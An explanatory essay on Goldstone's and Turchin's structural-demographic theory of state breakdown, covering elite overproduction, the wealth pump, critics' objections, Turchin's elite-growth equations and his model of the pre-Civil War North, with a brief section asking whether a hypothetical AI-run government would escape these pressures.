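# Elite overproduction and state breakdown: the structural-demographic theory, and whether an AI regime would escape it

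## The theory in outline, and the question about AI rule

Structural-demographic theory explains why states break down, meaning that a central government loses control of its country through revolution, civil war or collapse. According to the theory, this happens when three troubles coincide: ordinary people's living standards fall, too many people compete for elite positions, and the government runs short of money and trust. Elites are the small part of a population that holds a disproportionate share of power, whether through office, wealth, force or ideas. The theory's central term, elite overproduction, means that there are more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the theory in the 1980s and calls it demographic-structural theory. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who moved into history, later widened its scope and reworked its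 mathematics.

### Where the theory came from

Goldstone started by asking why revolutions cluster in time. One wave crossed Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the middle of the seventeenth century, and another came in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. As a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1970s, he noticed that revolutions differ from riots, strikes and coups in how many conflicts go on at once. Elites fight the state and each other, peasants fight landlords, and workers fight employers. If these conflicts arose independently, revolutions would be scattered at random through history, so a common cause had to be acting on all the parties, in many countries, at particular times.

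Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls that he came to study population by accident. A professor's bad back cost him a teaching job in the autumn of 1978, and the only opening left was in a course on American family demography. There he learned how much the postwar baby boom had disrupted housing, universities, the job market and the federal budget. He reasoned that a longer population surge in a pre-industrial economy should do far more damage, and he spent several weeks that winter in the library looking for evidence. He found that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It had hardly grown at all during the two quiet periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760.

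The quiet periods are the better evidence, because population growth is common and finding it before revolutions would prove little if it were just as common at other times. Even so, two slow trends that rise and fall together over four centuries provide only a handful of independent observations, so the theory also needed detailed cases to support it.

Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the idea. Theda Skocpol, a committee member and leading theorist of revolution, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel when population presses on them. She also thought peasants and workers always had grievances and only waited for a crisis at the top. Goldstone thought ordinary people's fortunes had risen and fallen, and that the falls mattered. He narrowed the project to one case, the English Revolution of 1640, for which historians had just assembled unusually good population data.

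Goldstone's 1983 article *Capitalist Origins of the English Revolution* disputed Marxist accounts, arguing that rising population, rising prices and fiscal distress troubled much of seventeenth-century Europe and were neither peculiarly English nor capitalist. In 1988, *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* compared the English crisis with those of the Ottoman Empire and Ming China. His 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, set out the theory in full and added the French Revolution and the European revolutions of 1848, among other cases. The American Sociological Association gave it a prize, but historians mostly rejected it. Lawrence Stone attacked it in the *New York Review of Books* as far too sweeping, although it drew on his own earlier work on surplus aspirants in England.

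Turchin took up the theory in 2003. In 2009 he and the Russian historian Sergey Nefedov published *Secular Cycles*, which applied it to ancient Rome and to medieval and early modern England, France and Russia. Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues studied modern Africa and West Asia, where a sudden escape from subsistence conditions can produce, 20 to 25 years later, an unusually large cohort of people in their twenties. More recently, *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) applied Goldstone's numerical index of political stress, which he first built for England, to present-day Poland.

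### Four components, and the difference between pressure and trigger

In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), Turchin describes a society as four interacting components: the population, the elites, the state and instability.

The population's size, age structure, wages and the share living in towns all matter. When villages have more workers than jobs, the surplus workers move to the cities, where crowds form more easily. A large cohort of young adults pushes down its own wages, and people in their twenties are also the easiest to radicalize.

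Among the elites Turchin counts people who inherited their standing, people who rose into it, and elite aspirants. An aspirant is someone who seeks an elite position, or who was born to one and may lose it; a younger son with no estate coming to him belongs here as much as an ambitious lawyer. Competition among them has a cost of its own. Rivals spend conspicuously to keep up appearances, and so the income that it takes to remain a member of the elite goes up just as the average share goes down. (Whom exactly to count is a matter of dispute.)

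The state has a size, a budget, a debt and some degree of legitimacy. Instability, which ranges from riots and terrorism to civil war, differs from the other components because it is a process rather than a group of people. Turchin includes it because it affects the others. Civil war, for example, raises death rates and lowers birth rates, and so shrinks the population whose growth helped cause it.

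The theory does not predict the date of a revolution. In his 1991 book, Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up slowly and measurably along a fault until a small slip releases it. He called the slow buildup structural pressure, and the slip is the trigger. In Tunisia the trigger was a fruit vendor who set himself on fire, and the Arab Spring followed. Nobody could have forecast that act, but an analyst could in principle have tracked wages, the number of unemployed graduates and the state of public finances beforehand. Turchin adds that pressure and triggers are not fully separate, since pressure produces many of the events that then act as triggers.

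Goldstone has since offered a second analogy, of a person wandering at random near the edge of a cliff. No one can predict which step will lead to a fall, but moving away from the edge would clearly be wise. The analogy fairly describes what this kind of theory can offer, which is a level of risk over a decade or two. But if pressure is high and nothing happens, a defender can always say that the trigger has not come yet. The theory can be refuted only if researchers measure pressure independently of the outcome, and if low pressure goes with calm as reliably as high pressure goes with trouble.

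### Five links from surplus to breakdown

The argument about elites is a chain of separate factual claims. Turchin (2013) explains the reasoning most fully in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History*, the draft of his later book *Ages of Discord*.

1. Contenders multiply. Elite families have children, and commoners climb. Turchin puts more weight on the climbing. When workers outnumber jobs, wages fall and employers prosper, so that more people grow rich enough to want rank as well as money.

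2. Positions do not keep pace. High office is a positional good, something whose supply cannot grow with demand because its value lies in rank or exclusivity. The United States has one president, nine Supreme Court justices and a hundred senators, however many people would like the posts. In early modern monarchies, Goldstone suggests, rising costs also left governments too poor to create new places.

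3. The excluded are aggrieved. Aspirants who fail can accept a lower station or challenge the people who hold the posts. Established elites often make the choice starker by closing ranks, as the patricians did in the early Roman Republic and as Venice did when it restricted entry to its Great Council in 1297. Aspirants who fail to gain a position and turn against the existing order become what Turchin calls a counter-elite.

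4. They organize factions and recruit a discontented population. Rival patronage networks form around ambitious leaders, and counter-elites look for followers among people who are angry about wages, rents or food prices. In Rome it was wealthy and prominent plebeians who carried on the long struggle against the patricians.

5. A weakened state can neither buy them off nor suppress them. A growing population needs a bigger army and a bigger bureaucracy, and inflation raises the price of both, while taxpayers of every rank resist. Impoverished members of the elite meanwhile press the government for salaried posts. In the end it goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt government soon loses control of its soldiers.

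Breakdown requires angry aspirants, a discontented public and a government short of money, all together. Without a discontented public, the aspirants have no followers, and a solvent government can often outspend or outlast a faction. Turchin's own example of Venice illustrates this, perhaps better than he intended. The city permanently shut most aspirants out of its ruling class, yet the republic lasted until 1797.

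Because its causal chain runs through elites, the theory differs from that of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population growth outruns the food supply. On a Malthusian view, the large fall in population from the Black Death of 1347–52 should have raised living standards and brought peace fairly soon, but Western Europe had about a century of disorder. Turchin attributes the delay to a surplus of nobles, which took generations to disappear as nobles killed each other in civil wars, left few heirs or sank into lower ranks. This explanation fits, but a theory that allows a lag of several generations could fit many other histories too. Showing that disorder ended when the surplus did would require figures on the number of nobles.

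### Population pressure or a wealth pump

Goldstone and Turchin emphasize different parts of the theory. For Goldstone it is above all "a theory of the impact of population change on institutions". The early modern states he studied were rigid. In England, the traditional land and parliamentary taxes failed to keep up with inflation, so the crown grew poorer even though it was not unusually extravagant, and it had to press its own elites for money. The outcome depends as much on the institutions as on the pressure they face. At the end of his 1991 book, Goldstone saw self-enriching elites, public debt and stagnant wages in the United States. He forecast a loss of economic standing and influence, but no breakdown of the state.

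Turchin argues that large states alternate between internal order and disorder in "secular cycles" of roughly two to three centuries. In his chronology, France went through three cycles (1150 to 1450, 1450 to 1660 and 1660 to 1870), each with a stable phase followed by an unstable one. He claims only that trouble tends to return on that timescale, not that the cycles have a fixed length.

He restated the theory's first step in terms of the labour market so that it would apply to industrial societies, where population growth no longer means hunger. An oversupply of workers depresses wages, whether it comes from a high birth rate, immigration or the movement of jobs abroad. He measures the effect with the relative wage, which is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head. A falling relative wage means workers are getting a smaller share of what the economy produces, even if their pay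 is rising.

The missing share goes to the elites, a transfer Turchin calls the wealth pump. It makes the majority poorer relative to the rest and creates more rich people who want power. Meanwhile, the number of positions of real power stays more or less fixed, according to INET Oxford's *Cliodynamics of End Times*, a notice for one of his talks. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are We Overproducing Elites and Instability?*, Turchin called the pump the root cause of America's trouble and dated its start to the 1970s, when wages stopped rising in step with productivity.

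The change affects what the theory predicts for a country whose population levels off. Such a country should become safer if population growth is the driver, but if the wealth pump is, it can go on producing both poverty and surplus elites for as long as pay lags behind output. Goldstone has largely accepted the change. In *A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone 2023), he credits Turchin with the relative wage as a major innovation and himself uses the wealth pump to describe nineteenth-century England. He also admits that he is "anything but an objective reviewer", having built the model on which Turchin's work rests, so the two men's agreement is weak evidence.

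### If the officials were machines

Goldstone and Turchin wrote about human rulers. Goldstone's essay mentions AI only as automation that will help companies do without union workers, which would add to the pressure on wages under a human government. Here, an AI regime means a hypothetical government in which AI systems make and carry out the decisions that human rulers and officials make now. The systems set taxes, command the police and appoint one another to whatever posts remain. Whether such a government would be exempt from elite overproduction depends on which of the five links would be missing.

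Some of these causes of breakdown look easy to remove under AI rule. AI officials have no children who compete for posts, and their number need not depend on anyone's ambition, since whoever or whatever controls the hardware decides how many to run. Grievance also seems removable if a system does not mind losing its post, which depends on whether it is status-seeking, meaning that it wants rank for its own sake.

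But people also want office for what they can do with it. An official who cares only about flood defences still has to compete for a budget with one who cares only about hospitals. The subsystems of an AI regime could be rivals in the same way, without any vanity, if each pursued its own task or goal and controlled some resources. Positions might also remain scarce under AI rule, since only one system can have final authority over a budget or an army.

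The human population would remain, and its living standards could fall under machine officials as they have under human ones. It would also include many able and ambitious people who could no longer hold government posts.

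## Who counts as an elite, and when there are too many

Whether a country has too many elites depends on who counts as one and what they are competing for. In *End Times*, his book for general readers, Turchin (2023) suggests "power holders" as a more descriptive name for elites, because their ability to influence other people, rather than intelligence or hard work, sets them apart.

### Kinds of power and kinds of elite

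Power in this sense takes four forms. Generals and police chiefs have coercion, which is force or the threat of it. Owners and chief executives have wealth. Officials and managers have administrative power, which works mostly because people are used to following a boss's orders. Columnists, public intellectuals and podcasters have the power to persuade. Each form has its own hierarchy, and some hierarchies matter more than others. In the United States, soldiers and police officers generally answer to people with other kinds of power, and Turchin treats J. Edgar Hoover, the first director of the FBI, as a rare exception.

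Turchin uses wealth as a rough proxy for power when he identifies American elites. A net worth of $1 million to $2 million puts someone in roughly the top tenth, which he calls the lower ranks of the elite. People at this level have more control over their own lives than over anyone else's, and real power over others tends to come with tens or hundreds of millions. The proxy is imperfect, since nine presidents, including Lincoln and Truman, never had $1 million in today's dollars. The distribution of wealth is also a smooth curve with no natural cutoff, so any count of American elites depends on the threshold the analyst picks.

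In *Structural-Demographic Theory*, a summary on his website, Turchin names four categories: established elites, who inherited their wealth and status; new elites, who rose by their own efforts; aspirants, who may base their claim to elite status on new money or educational credentials as well as on birth; and counter-elites, the aspirants who failed and became radicals.

Turchin does not always keep to these definitions. In *End Times*, established elites are the people who already hold positions, however they got them, and a counter-elite is anyone willing to break the rules to get ahead. This definition of a counter-elite would include a successful cheat who was never turned down for anything but exclude a radical lawyer who obeys every election law. The theory's causal chain depends on the website's definition, because the chain involves people whose failure turns them against the existing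 order.

Most people who hold a position also want a better one. A one-star general wants a second star, and someone with $10 million wants $100 million, so the same person can be established at one level and an aspirant at the next. An analyst who adds up elites and aspirants must avoid counting such people twice.

### Four hard cases

The younger son of a noble house is plainly an aspirant, and fairly easy to count. If a hundred noble families each have one estate and two surviving sons, a hundred sons have no estate. A historian with good genealogies can count them without knowing what they wanted. Some may have been content to drop into the gentry or the peasantry, so the count is an upper limit on how many of them sought an elite position.

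A law graduate without a post is harder to classify, because a law degree is a bid for power in some countries and only a qualification in others. In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk borrows an example from Samuel Huntington. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the field could absorb. Only 22 percent of Koreans could read in 1945, so a law degree was a plausible claim to a place near the top. In the United States, where around half of working-age adults have some kind of college degree, a law graduate who ends up working in insurance may never have expected to hold power.

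A rich merchant whom the law bars from office belongs to the elite by wealth but is an aspirant in politics. He may be more dangerous than a penniless graduate because he can pay for a following. The wealthy plebeians who led the struggle against Rome's patricians were in this position. A definition based on income alone would class them as satisfied.

Some billionaires have plenty of power but don't seek office. Turchin answers that many politically ambitious rich people fund professional politicians instead of running themselves, and he cites the cost of campaigns. The average winner of a House seat spent about $400,000 in 1990 and $2.35 million in 2020, while the average for Senate winners rose from $3.9 million to $27 million. But donors differ from disappointed office-seekers, because several donors can back the same senator and all be pleased with him. A billionaire who cares only about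 his business adds nothing to the surplus of aspirants. The number of rich people is a good guide to the number of political aspirants only if a fairly steady share of them want power over the government.

### Contenders per position

Turchin's short definition of elite overproduction is that a society has more elites and aspirants than positions for them. This would cover every society, since he concedes in *End Times* that there are always more aspirants than positions. He says there that overproduction develops when demand for positions "massively exceeds" supply, but he gives no figure for "massively". In his interview with the Niskanen Center, he said that some competition is good and that too much of it destroys cooperation. Overproduction is therefore a matter of degree, and the ratio of contenders to positions becomes dangerous somewhere above one.

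Peter Turchin explains the ratio of competitors to positions with a version of musical chairs in which the number of chairs stays at ten and the number of players grows. With eleven players, one is left standing. With thirty, twenty are, so the number of losers increases twentyfold while the number of players nearly triples. In general, if A people compete for P positions, A − P of them lose, or A/P − 1 per position.

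Turchin rightly calls this amplification a generic feature of elite overproduction, but it is large only when the numbers of players and chairs start out close. If a hundred people compete for ten chairs, doubling the players raises the losers from 90 to 190, only slightly more than double. Turchin applies the amplification to American elections, where candidates have presumably outnumbered offices for a long time.

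His figures do show a large increase in rich households. The number of American households worth at least $10 million in constant 1995 dollars rose from about 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019. Their share of all households rose from 0.08 to 0.54 percent, while the number of seats in Congress stayed the same. The number of people who visibly competed for office rose much less. Nineteen congressional candidates spent $1 million or more of their own money in 2000, and 36 did so in 2020, a few dozen people out of several hundred thousand rich households.

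The ratio is different from inequality, which concerns how income or wealth is distributed. A country could be extremely unequal and have no surplus of elites, if a small landowning class had a position for each of its children and nobody else sought one. People could also compete fiercely for a few ministerial posts in a country where incomes are fairly equal. But inequality probably increases the competition, because the better the winners live compared with everyone else, the more people will want to compete.

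Graduate unemployment is also different from elite overproduction, though popular accounts often conflate them. The Coddling Movie's *Degrees of Discontent*, for instance, draws on a membership survey of the Democratic Socialists of America to conclude that Turchin was right about surplus elites. Of the members aged 25 or older, 80 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 45 percent reported household incomes below $60,000. These figures suggest that many members earn less than they had hoped, but not that they ever sought positions of power.

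In France the argument concerns *déclassement*, the loss of the social standing that a degree once brought. Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, questions whether this is the main reason young graduates turn to the far left. A quarter of French people aged 25 to 34 have a master's-level degree, and nine in ten such graduates had jobs six years after finishing their studies. These figures rule out mass unemployment among them, but don't show whether the jobs matched their hopes, let alone how many people were competing for each ministry post.

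Turchin is partly to blame for the confusion, because the preface to *End Times* lists an "overproduction of young graduates with advanced degrees" among the warning signs. But in *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, a list of articles on his website, he notes a *Le Monde* inquiry in which he opposes restricting access to university. This suggests that he does not think the surplus consists simply of graduates.

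The theory also resembles an older one, the circulation of elites, which the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) proposed. Pareto held that in a revolution one elite replaces another, and that ordinary people take part as followers. Turchin agrees that members of the elite lead, but he worries about how many people compete for elite positions, while Pareto worried about the quality of those who hold them. Pareto thought that a ruling class that shuts out the ablest people beneath it decays and eventually falls, so careers should be open to talent. A country could follow that advice and still have a dangerous surplus, because opening the competition to everyone changes who gets a position but leaves at least as many people without one, and probably more, since new competitors will join.

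### Does the definition shift?

Several critics think that Turchin changes his definition of an elite to suit the period. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who reviewed *End Times* for the *New York Times*, argues that Turchin can find elite overproduction in so many eras because his elite is sometimes the top 1 percent of incomes, sometimes the top 10 percent and sometimes any college-educated professional. Mounk quotes this passage in his Persuasion essay. Compact's *End Times* review also criticizes a category that stretches from the ultra-rich to academics and online influencers.

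Mounk distinguishes two hypotheses about elite overproduction. On the broad one, elites are people with high incomes or wealth, and America is unstable because far more people aspire to prosperity than can achieve it. On the narrow one, elites hold scarce, prestigious positions such as elected office, and the instability comes from the many people who sought these positions and failed to get them. Mounk says Turchin switches between these definitions. For the antebellum South, Turchin counts elites by income and finds that their number roughly tripled every decade between 1840 and 1870, but for later periods he counts only people in rare positions of honour or influence.

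Mounk cites the comfortable finances of American graduates as evidence against the broad hypothesis. Median household income was $80,610 nationally, $117,600 for people with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for people with a professional degree. About 5 percent of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, whereas youth unemployment in China was around 20 percent. Many new graduates start in jobs that don't require a degree, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found this was no more common than three decades earlier.

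On the narrow hypothesis, Mounk grants that thousands of people fail to become novelists, actors or professors, but he argues that nearly all of them can find decent work elsewhere and that there have always been such people. In the 1970s, new history PhDs outnumbered advertised jobs about as badly as they do now. He also argues that frustrated academics did not bring Donald Trump to power. Steve Bannon has little in common with a historian who cannot get tenure, and most of the Americans who newly embraced Trump were working-class voters.

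All this is a good answer to anyone who thinks that American graduates in general have become a desperate surplus class, but a weaker answer to Turchin. Mounk defines the narrow hypothesis by elected office but tests it mostly on the arts and academia, whereas the main example in *End Times* is rich people who go into politics. Trump, who had never held public office before he became president, is one of them. His working-class support also fits the theory, which predicts that counter-elites will find their followers among people whose living standards have fallen. Goldstone similarly complains in his review essay that a *Sunday Times* headline reduced decades of research to the idea that we have too many elites.

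The best reply to the objection that the definition of "elite" shifts comes from an earlier dispute. The blogger Scott Alexander had looked into whether Turchin picked only the data series that suited him. Turchin answered in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory has a few fundamental variables, including elite overproduction, and that he measures them through proxies, which are quantities that correlate closely with them. On this reading, "elite" always means people with power, and only the proxy changes from one society to another. *End Times* openly uses wealth as such a proxy.

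The defence is reasonable, provided that somebody checks the proxies against the thing itself. For the United States, Turchin, in *Research Program*, uses three: the size of the largest fortunes, the cost of elite education, and polarization in Congress. None of these is a count of contenders or of positions. Polarization is moreover one of the effects that a surplus of elites should have, so using it as a sign of the surplus assumes part of what the theory needs to prove. (Turchin does describe the three as proxies for elite competition as well as overproduction, which is more accurate.)

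Fukuyama and Mounk are therefore partly right. Turchin's idea of an elite is stable enough, but he does not set a threshold for belonging to it, so an analyst who chose one after seeing the outcome could find a surplus almost anywhere.

### Positional goods, and why scarcity is not enough

Mounk's narrow hypothesis depends on the idea of a positional good. He cites a definition that covers goods whose scarcity is absolute or socially imposed, and goods that suffer from crowding. High office and front seats at the opera both qualify. Economic growth cannot put everyone in the front row, even though it can give every family a warmer house.

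Elite positions can be scarce in either way. A kingdom has only one throne. Only a rule limits the number of seats in a parliament, but if the parliament doubled that number, each member would have less influence. Credentials suffer from crowding, because universities can award any number of law degrees, but if the number of graduates doubles and the number of judgeships does not, each graduate's chance of becoming a judge falls by half. Wealth is a mixture, because everyone can become richer but only 1 percent of households can be in the top 1 percent. Growth could therefore cure the discontent that the broad hypothesis describes, but not the kind in the narrow one.

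This is a puzzle for the narrow hypothesis. If top posts are always scarce, some contenders always lose, in quiet decades as well as violent ones. The United States had only one presidency in both 1955 and 2020, for example. A constant shortage can't explain why states break down at some times and not at others, so something else must vary.

Turchin usually proposes the number of contenders per post as the measure of whether there are too many elites. P2P Foundation's *Elite Overproduction* quotes Alexander's account of how this ratio could rise before industrialization: there is only one king however large the population grows, nobles eat better than peasants and may multiply faster, and the nobility grows in boom times. The ratio can also rise because posts disappear. Advertised jobs for historians collapsed after the Great Recession of 2008, while universities kept awarding PhDs at a high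 rate.

Expectations can change even when the number of qualified people does not. Huntington argued in 1968 that countries which modernize quickly educate people faster than they can offer them middle-class lives. He thought that disappointed people cause more extreme unrest the more educated they are, with alienated university graduates preparing revolutions and people who left school early causing more frequent but less serious unrest. On this account, someone becomes an aspirant when a position starts to seem within reach. Mounk accepts the argument for postwar South Korea and perhaps for India today, but not for the United States. Expectations are also much harder to measure than the number of noblemen, so researchers may be tempted to infer them from the unrest they are supposed to explain.

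Finally, losing can leave people worse off than it used to. A Korean law graduate around 1960 might face unemployment or unskilled factory work. Mounk thinks that virtually any failed American writer or professor could be earning well above the median wage within five years, perhaps as an advertising executive or an assistant dean. If thirty people compete for ten posts, twenty lose in either country, but the Koreans have more reason to be angry. Inequality and conspicuous consumption among rivals both widen the gap between winning and losing.

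The remedy depends on which of these is at work. A good second-best career would calm people who fear the consequences of losing, even if the government created no new posts, but it would do little for a rich man who wants to be president. Mounk's evidence is mostly about the consequences of losing, and it is strong on that point. It doesn't show whether the number of rich and ambitious people per position of real power has grown.

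## How elite numbers grow in Turchin's model

Few countries have usable counts of their elites, let alone of elite aspirants, so Turchin estimates elite numbers from wages. His 2013 article on modelling social pressures gives one equation for the size of the elite and another for its average income. He applies them to the northern United States before the Civil War and to the whole country since the late 1920s.

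### Two equations

The number of elites changes because they have children and die, and because people rise into the elite or drop out of it. If E is the number of elites and N is the general population, Turchin writes

dE/dt = rE + μN

where dE/dt is the yearly change in elite numbers and r is the growth rate from births minus deaths. The last symbol, μ, is net upward mobility: the number of people who rise into the elite in a year, minus the number who fall out of it, as a fraction of the population.

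Mobility depends on the relative wage, w, because more commoners get rich when workers' pay lags behind GDP per head. The formula is

μ = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people rise into the elite as fall out of it, and μ₀ sets how strongly mobility responds to wages. The elite gains members when w is below w₀, faster the lower w goes, and loses them when w is above w₀.

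The theory is concerned with the elite's share of the population, e = E/N. If elites and commoners have the same natural growth rate, births and deaths change E and N in the same proportion and drop out of the calculation, which leaves

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

The second equation starts from the assumption that elites divide among themselves whatever workers do not receive. Total output is G, and workers' pay is the wage W times the number of workers L, so the elites have G − WL to share. Dividing by E gives their average income, and dividing again by GDP per head gives relative elite income:

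ε = (1 − λw)/e

λ is the employed share of the population, about half, since N includes children and the old. Workers receive a fraction λw of output and elites receive the rest. The formula leaves out the state, which is tolerable for nineteenth-century America, where the state took a few percent of GDP. A bigger simplification is that the formula treats all workers as earning an urban worker's wage, though most Americans then lived on farms.

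### Why average elite income rises and then falls

Suppose μ₀ is 0.002, w₀ is 1, λ is 0.5, and the elite is 1 percent of the population. While w is 1, there is no net movement into the elite. Elites and workers each receive half of output, so the average member of the elite receives 50 times GDP per head. If w then falls to 0.8 and stays there, the elite's share of the population grows by 0.002 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0005 a year, or 0.05 percentage points.

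| | Elite share of population (e) | Elite share of output | Relative elite income (ε) | e/ε (just after the fall = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before wages fall | 1% | 50% | 50 | 1.2 |
| Just after | 1% | 60% | 60 | 1 |
| 4 years later | 1.2% | 60% | 50 | 1.4 |
| 20 years later | 2% | 60% | 30 | 4 |

The elites gain at first because their share of output jumps as soon as wages fall. Their numbers respond slowly but go on rising for as long as wages stay low. The elites cannot take more than the whole of output, but the equation sets no limit on their numbers. After four years the newcomers have cancelled the gain, and after twenty the average member of the elite receives half as much as just after the wage cut.

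Because ε is an average, it can fall even while the richest do better than ever. Turchin expects this to happen, with a few people at the top pulling away and large parts of the elite falling behind. He therefore reads a low ε as a sign of fierce competition, not as the income of a typical rich household.

The last column of the table is elite mobilization potential, or EMP, which is one factor in Turchin's wider index of political stress. In full it is

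EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

where s is the number of government posts per head of population. If s does not change, it only sets the scale, and EMP is proportional to e/ε. In the example e doubles and ε halves, so EMP quadruples. Substituting the formula for ε gives e²/(1 − λw), so EMP grows with the square of the elite share. Each extra member of the elite is counted twice, once as a rival for posts and once as another person with a claim on the surplus.

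The squaring has some logic, but it results from Turchin's choice to multiply economic and political competition. If he had added them, a growing elite would raise EMP less steeply. He has no direct evidence that an elite of 2 percent is four times as easy to mobilize as an elite of 1 percent.

The equation for e also lacks any feedback from elite incomes. Its right-hand side depends only on wages, so commoners keep entering the elite at the same rate even when elite incomes have collapsed and there is little to gain by joining. Turchin acknowledges that models of this kind leave out feedbacks and are not suited to long-run forecasts. E also counts all the rich, whether or not they want office.

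### The northern states from 1790 to 1870

Turchin's model of the period before the Civil War covers four populous states: Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. The causal chain starts with farmland. The rural population grows by 2.5 percent a year until it approaches the 3.5 million that the land can support. As farms run out, young people leave for the cities.

If N is the rural population and K is its limit, the share of natural growth that leaves for the cities is (N/K)⁵. When the countryside is half full, only 3 percent of the increase leaves. At 80 percent full, a third leaves, and at 90 percent, nearly three fifths. Because of the fifth power, migration is negligible for decades and then becomes heavy within a generation.

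In the cities, the relative wage depends on the demand for labour, D, and on the urban population:

w = a(D/λN_urb)^β

Turchin sets a to 1 and β to 0.5, so w is proportional to the square root of demand divided by supply. If the number of workers doubles while demand stays constant, w falls by about 30 percent. Demand grows by 3 percent a year and natural increase adds 1.5 percent to the cities' population, so wages grow faster than output until migrants add more than another 1.5 percent a year. In the model, that happens around 1820, and w starts to fall.

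The elite responds later, because w must first fall below w₀. Until 1840 elite numbers fall slightly relative to the population of the fast-growing cities. Mobility then becomes strongly upward as artisans become manufacturers, and the elite share reaches 2 percent in 1860 and 3 percent in 1870. Average elite income is flat until about 1820, rises for two decades and then declines. EMP falls until the 1830s and rises sharply in the 1850s.

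In the model, the wage turns down around 1820 because the land is filling up, even though rural population and the demand for labour have both been growing smoothly. This is Turchin's best result. It shows that the downturn need not have had a sudden cause, such as a bank failure or a change of policy.

How much the rest of the fit proves depends on where the numbers came from.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
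|---|---|---|
| Rural natural growth | 2.5% a year | Middle of an observed decline from 3% to 2% |
| Rural limit (K) | 3.5 million | Level at which the rural population settled after 1850 |
| GDP growth per head | 1% a year | Observed |
| Urban natural growth | 1.5% a year | Set below the rural rate because cities were unhealthy |
| Migration exponent | 5 | A "reasonable compromise" |
| Growth in demand for labour | 3% a year | Inferred partly from the fact that relative wages fell |
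| Wage exponent (β) | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Elite natural growth | 2.5% a year | Set equal to the rural rate |
| Elite share of the urban population in 1790 | 1% | Assumed |
| μ₀ and w₀ | 0.002 and 1 | Assumed |

The population curves match the record partly because, as Turchin says, he used the record to set them. The growth of demand for labour is more of a problem, because he infers from the fall in relative wages that it was slower than the growth of the urban workforce, then uses it to explain why relative wages fell. He also leaves out immigration from Europe and emigration to the West because, he argues, the two roughly cancelled out before 1880. A more detailed version that included them gave similar results.

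In his book draft, Turchin calls the model explanatory rather than predictive and says that he does not test it on independent data. He uses it to check whether his verbal argument is coherent and whether plausible numbers can reproduce the trends. They can, but the model has ten adjustable quantities and the trends are only a handful of smooth curves, so a model based on a different argument could easily reproduce them as well.

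### Did elite numbers triple every decade?

Turchin writes that elite numbers roughly tripled in every decade from 1840 to 1870. That would be about a 27-fold increase, which is hard to reconcile with the elite share of the population rising from about 1 percent to 3. He describes this as a share of the general population in his text, but as a share of the urban population in the caption of his graph.

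In his equations, the urban population grows about 5.3-fold over those thirty years and the total population about 1.9-fold. If the elite's share of the urban population triples, the number of elites grows about 16-fold, or 2.5-fold per decade. If its share of the total population triples, the number grows less than sixfold, or 1.8-fold per decade. The tripling is right only if the elite had fallen to about 0.6 percent of the urban population by 1840. Turchin says that elites lost ground in the 1830s, when large numbers of migrants were moving to the cities, but he calls the loss slight.

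In the 2013 article, at least, this tripling is a result of the model's equations for four northern states. Mounk's complaint about shifting definitions relies on it as though Turchin had counted elites in the South by their income.

Actual counts show fast growth, though not as fast as that. Turchin cites the historian Lee Soltow's national estimates from the census, which asked people what their land and buildings were worth. The number of free men who owned at least $10,000 of real estate grew 2.6-fold between 1850 and 1860, from about 85,000 to 220,000, and their share of adult free men rose from 1.7 to 3.1 percent. The number grew 1.7-fold in the next decade, to 365,000 white men in 1870, but prices rose by 57 percent over the same period, so some of these men passed $10,000 only because of inflation.

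New York had 59 residents worth $100,000 or more in 1828 and 440 in 1856, so the number doubled about every ten years. In Boston it rose from 79 in 1835 to 342 in 1860, doubling about every twelve years. The wealthy class was clearly growing much faster than the population, which is all the theory requires. But EMP depends on the square of the elite share, so a model that overstates elite growth overstates the growth of political stress by much more.

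The same equation, applied to twentieth-century wages, gives a slow decline in the elite share from the Depression to about 1980 and then a roughly threefold rise. Turchin compares this with the share of households worth over $1 million in constant dollars, which rose from 2.9 percent in 1983 to 6.3 percent in 2007, and the share worth over $5 million, which rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. The first share roughly doubled and the second roughly quadrupled, so the model's threefold rise falls between them. But Turchin chose the value of μ₀, which he says alone determines the amplitude of the curve, so this agreement about the amount of growth is weak support for the model.

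The timing of the growth is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the choice of μ₀, but the match is only rough. The share of millionaires was 3.0 percent in 1995, almost the same as in 1983, and nearly all the growth came later. An accelerating rise would look flat at first, but so would a rise that began with the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Turchin also gives figures for the number of contenders per position, which are better evidence than counts of rich people. In 2000, 1,233 candidates ran for the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, or 2.8 per seat. In 2010 there were 1,897, or 4.4 per seat, an increase of 54 percent. But there were only 1,377 in 2008, so most of the increase came in one election, and the number fell to 1,711 in 2012. A pressure that builds up over decades should produce a steadier rise.

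### A northern model and a war over slavery

Turchin models only the North because he thinks most of the pressure came from there, while the South was on the defensive. In his book draft, he argues that Americans had disagreed about slavery and tariffs since the founding of the republic, so these disputes alone cannot explain why politics split along sectional lines after 1845. He points to a change in the North, where the number of rich people had grown.

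An alliance of southern planters and northeastern merchants had governed the early republic. Both groups had grown rich on cotton, and both wanted low tariffs. The new manufacturers wanted high tariffs to keep out foreign goods, and public money for canals and railways. Southerners stood in their way. They had extra seats in the House because the Constitution counted three fifths of the slaves when it apportioned them, and they held half the Senate and more than half of the top federal posts. Of the 7,000 Americans worth at least $110,000, about 4,500 lived in the South.

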